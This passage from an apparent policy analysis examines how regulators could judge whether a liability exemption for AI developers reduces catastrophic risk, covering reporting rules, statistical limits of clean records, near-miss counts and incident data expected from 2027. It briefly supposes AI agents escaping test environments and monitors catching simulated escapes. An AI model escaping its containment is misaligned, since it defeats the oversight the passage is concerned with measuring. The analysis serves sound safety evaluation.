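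The law should require the same reports from both groups, starting at least a year or two before the exemption begins. The regulator also needs figures on how much people use each model, because a developer whose customers double may have more incidents without becoming less careful. Independent researchers should get access to the underlying records, under confidentiality rules if necessary, because a regulator that promoted an exemption has a reason to defend it.

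### The limit for rare disasters

Even good data can't show directly whether an exemption prevents catastrophes. Suppose six exempt developers operate for five years and none causes one. That is 30 firm-years without a catastrophe. If the risk per developer is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)^30

This equals 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is still about 10% per developer per year. At that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the six developers would be nearly even each year. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 firm-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years with six developers.

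Comparing exempt developers with others is harder still. If an exemption halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of 30 clean firm-years would rise from 55% to 74%. A clean record would be likely either way, so it would hardly help show whether the exemption worked.

The uncertainty is larger than these figures show. Developers use similar methods and might share the same undiscovered flaw, so a year at one developer is not independent of a year at another. Their models also change quickly, so five safe years with older models may be weak evidence about the next one.

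#### Near-misses

Near-misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. For example, an AI agent might escape its test environment and trigger an alarm before it damages anything. If an exempt developer has twice as many escapes as before, the regulator can investigate without waiting for a disaster.

The weakness of counting near-misses is that the proportion that turn into catastrophes can change. Suppose developers have 200 escapes a year and one in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, which gives 0.2 expected catastrophes a year. Under an exemption, they put more effort into preventing escapes but cut back on monitoring. Escapes fall to 100, but one in 250 now leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes doubles to 0.4 a year, while the near-miss figures show a 50% improvement.

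OSHA judges its scheme mainly by rates of personal injury, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board later found that managers had relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety.

Near-miss reports should therefore record which safeguards failed and which one stopped the incident. An evaluator can then test the safeguard that stopped it separately, for example by checking how often monitors notice a simulated escape. But near-miss reports cover only the routes to disaster that somebody has noticed.

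### When the data will arrive

Some useful data should start to appear in 2027, although none of these sources was designed to test an exemption.

| From | Data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | California's annual summaries of safety incidents | The state combines the reports and removes identifying details |
| January 2027 | Incident reports to Illinois, normally within 72 hours | Outside researchers may not see them |
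| December 2027 | Technical files on listed high-risk AI systems in the EU | Authorities see most files only if they ask |
| 2028 | Summaries and redacted copies of Illinois's annual audits | Developers choose their auditors and can remove sensitive details |

Researchers could use California's summaries to see whether incidents are becoming more common overall, but not to compare exempt developers with others. Singer and colleagues also think the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

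The Illinois audits will be more useful because each one covers a named developer. Because 30 days are allowed for publication, results from an audit finished late in 2028 might not appear until January 2029. The first audits could also serve as a baseline, since they will cover developers that have no liability shield in Illinois. An evaluator could have two rounds of earlier audits for comparison if a legislature introduced a shield in 2030, but would have none if it introduced one in 2027.

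Auditors will probably get better at finding problems during those years, so they could report more deviations even if developers become more careful. To distinguish better auditing from changes in developers' behavior, the state would need to keep some of the original test records and have later auditors re-examine them with the newer methods.
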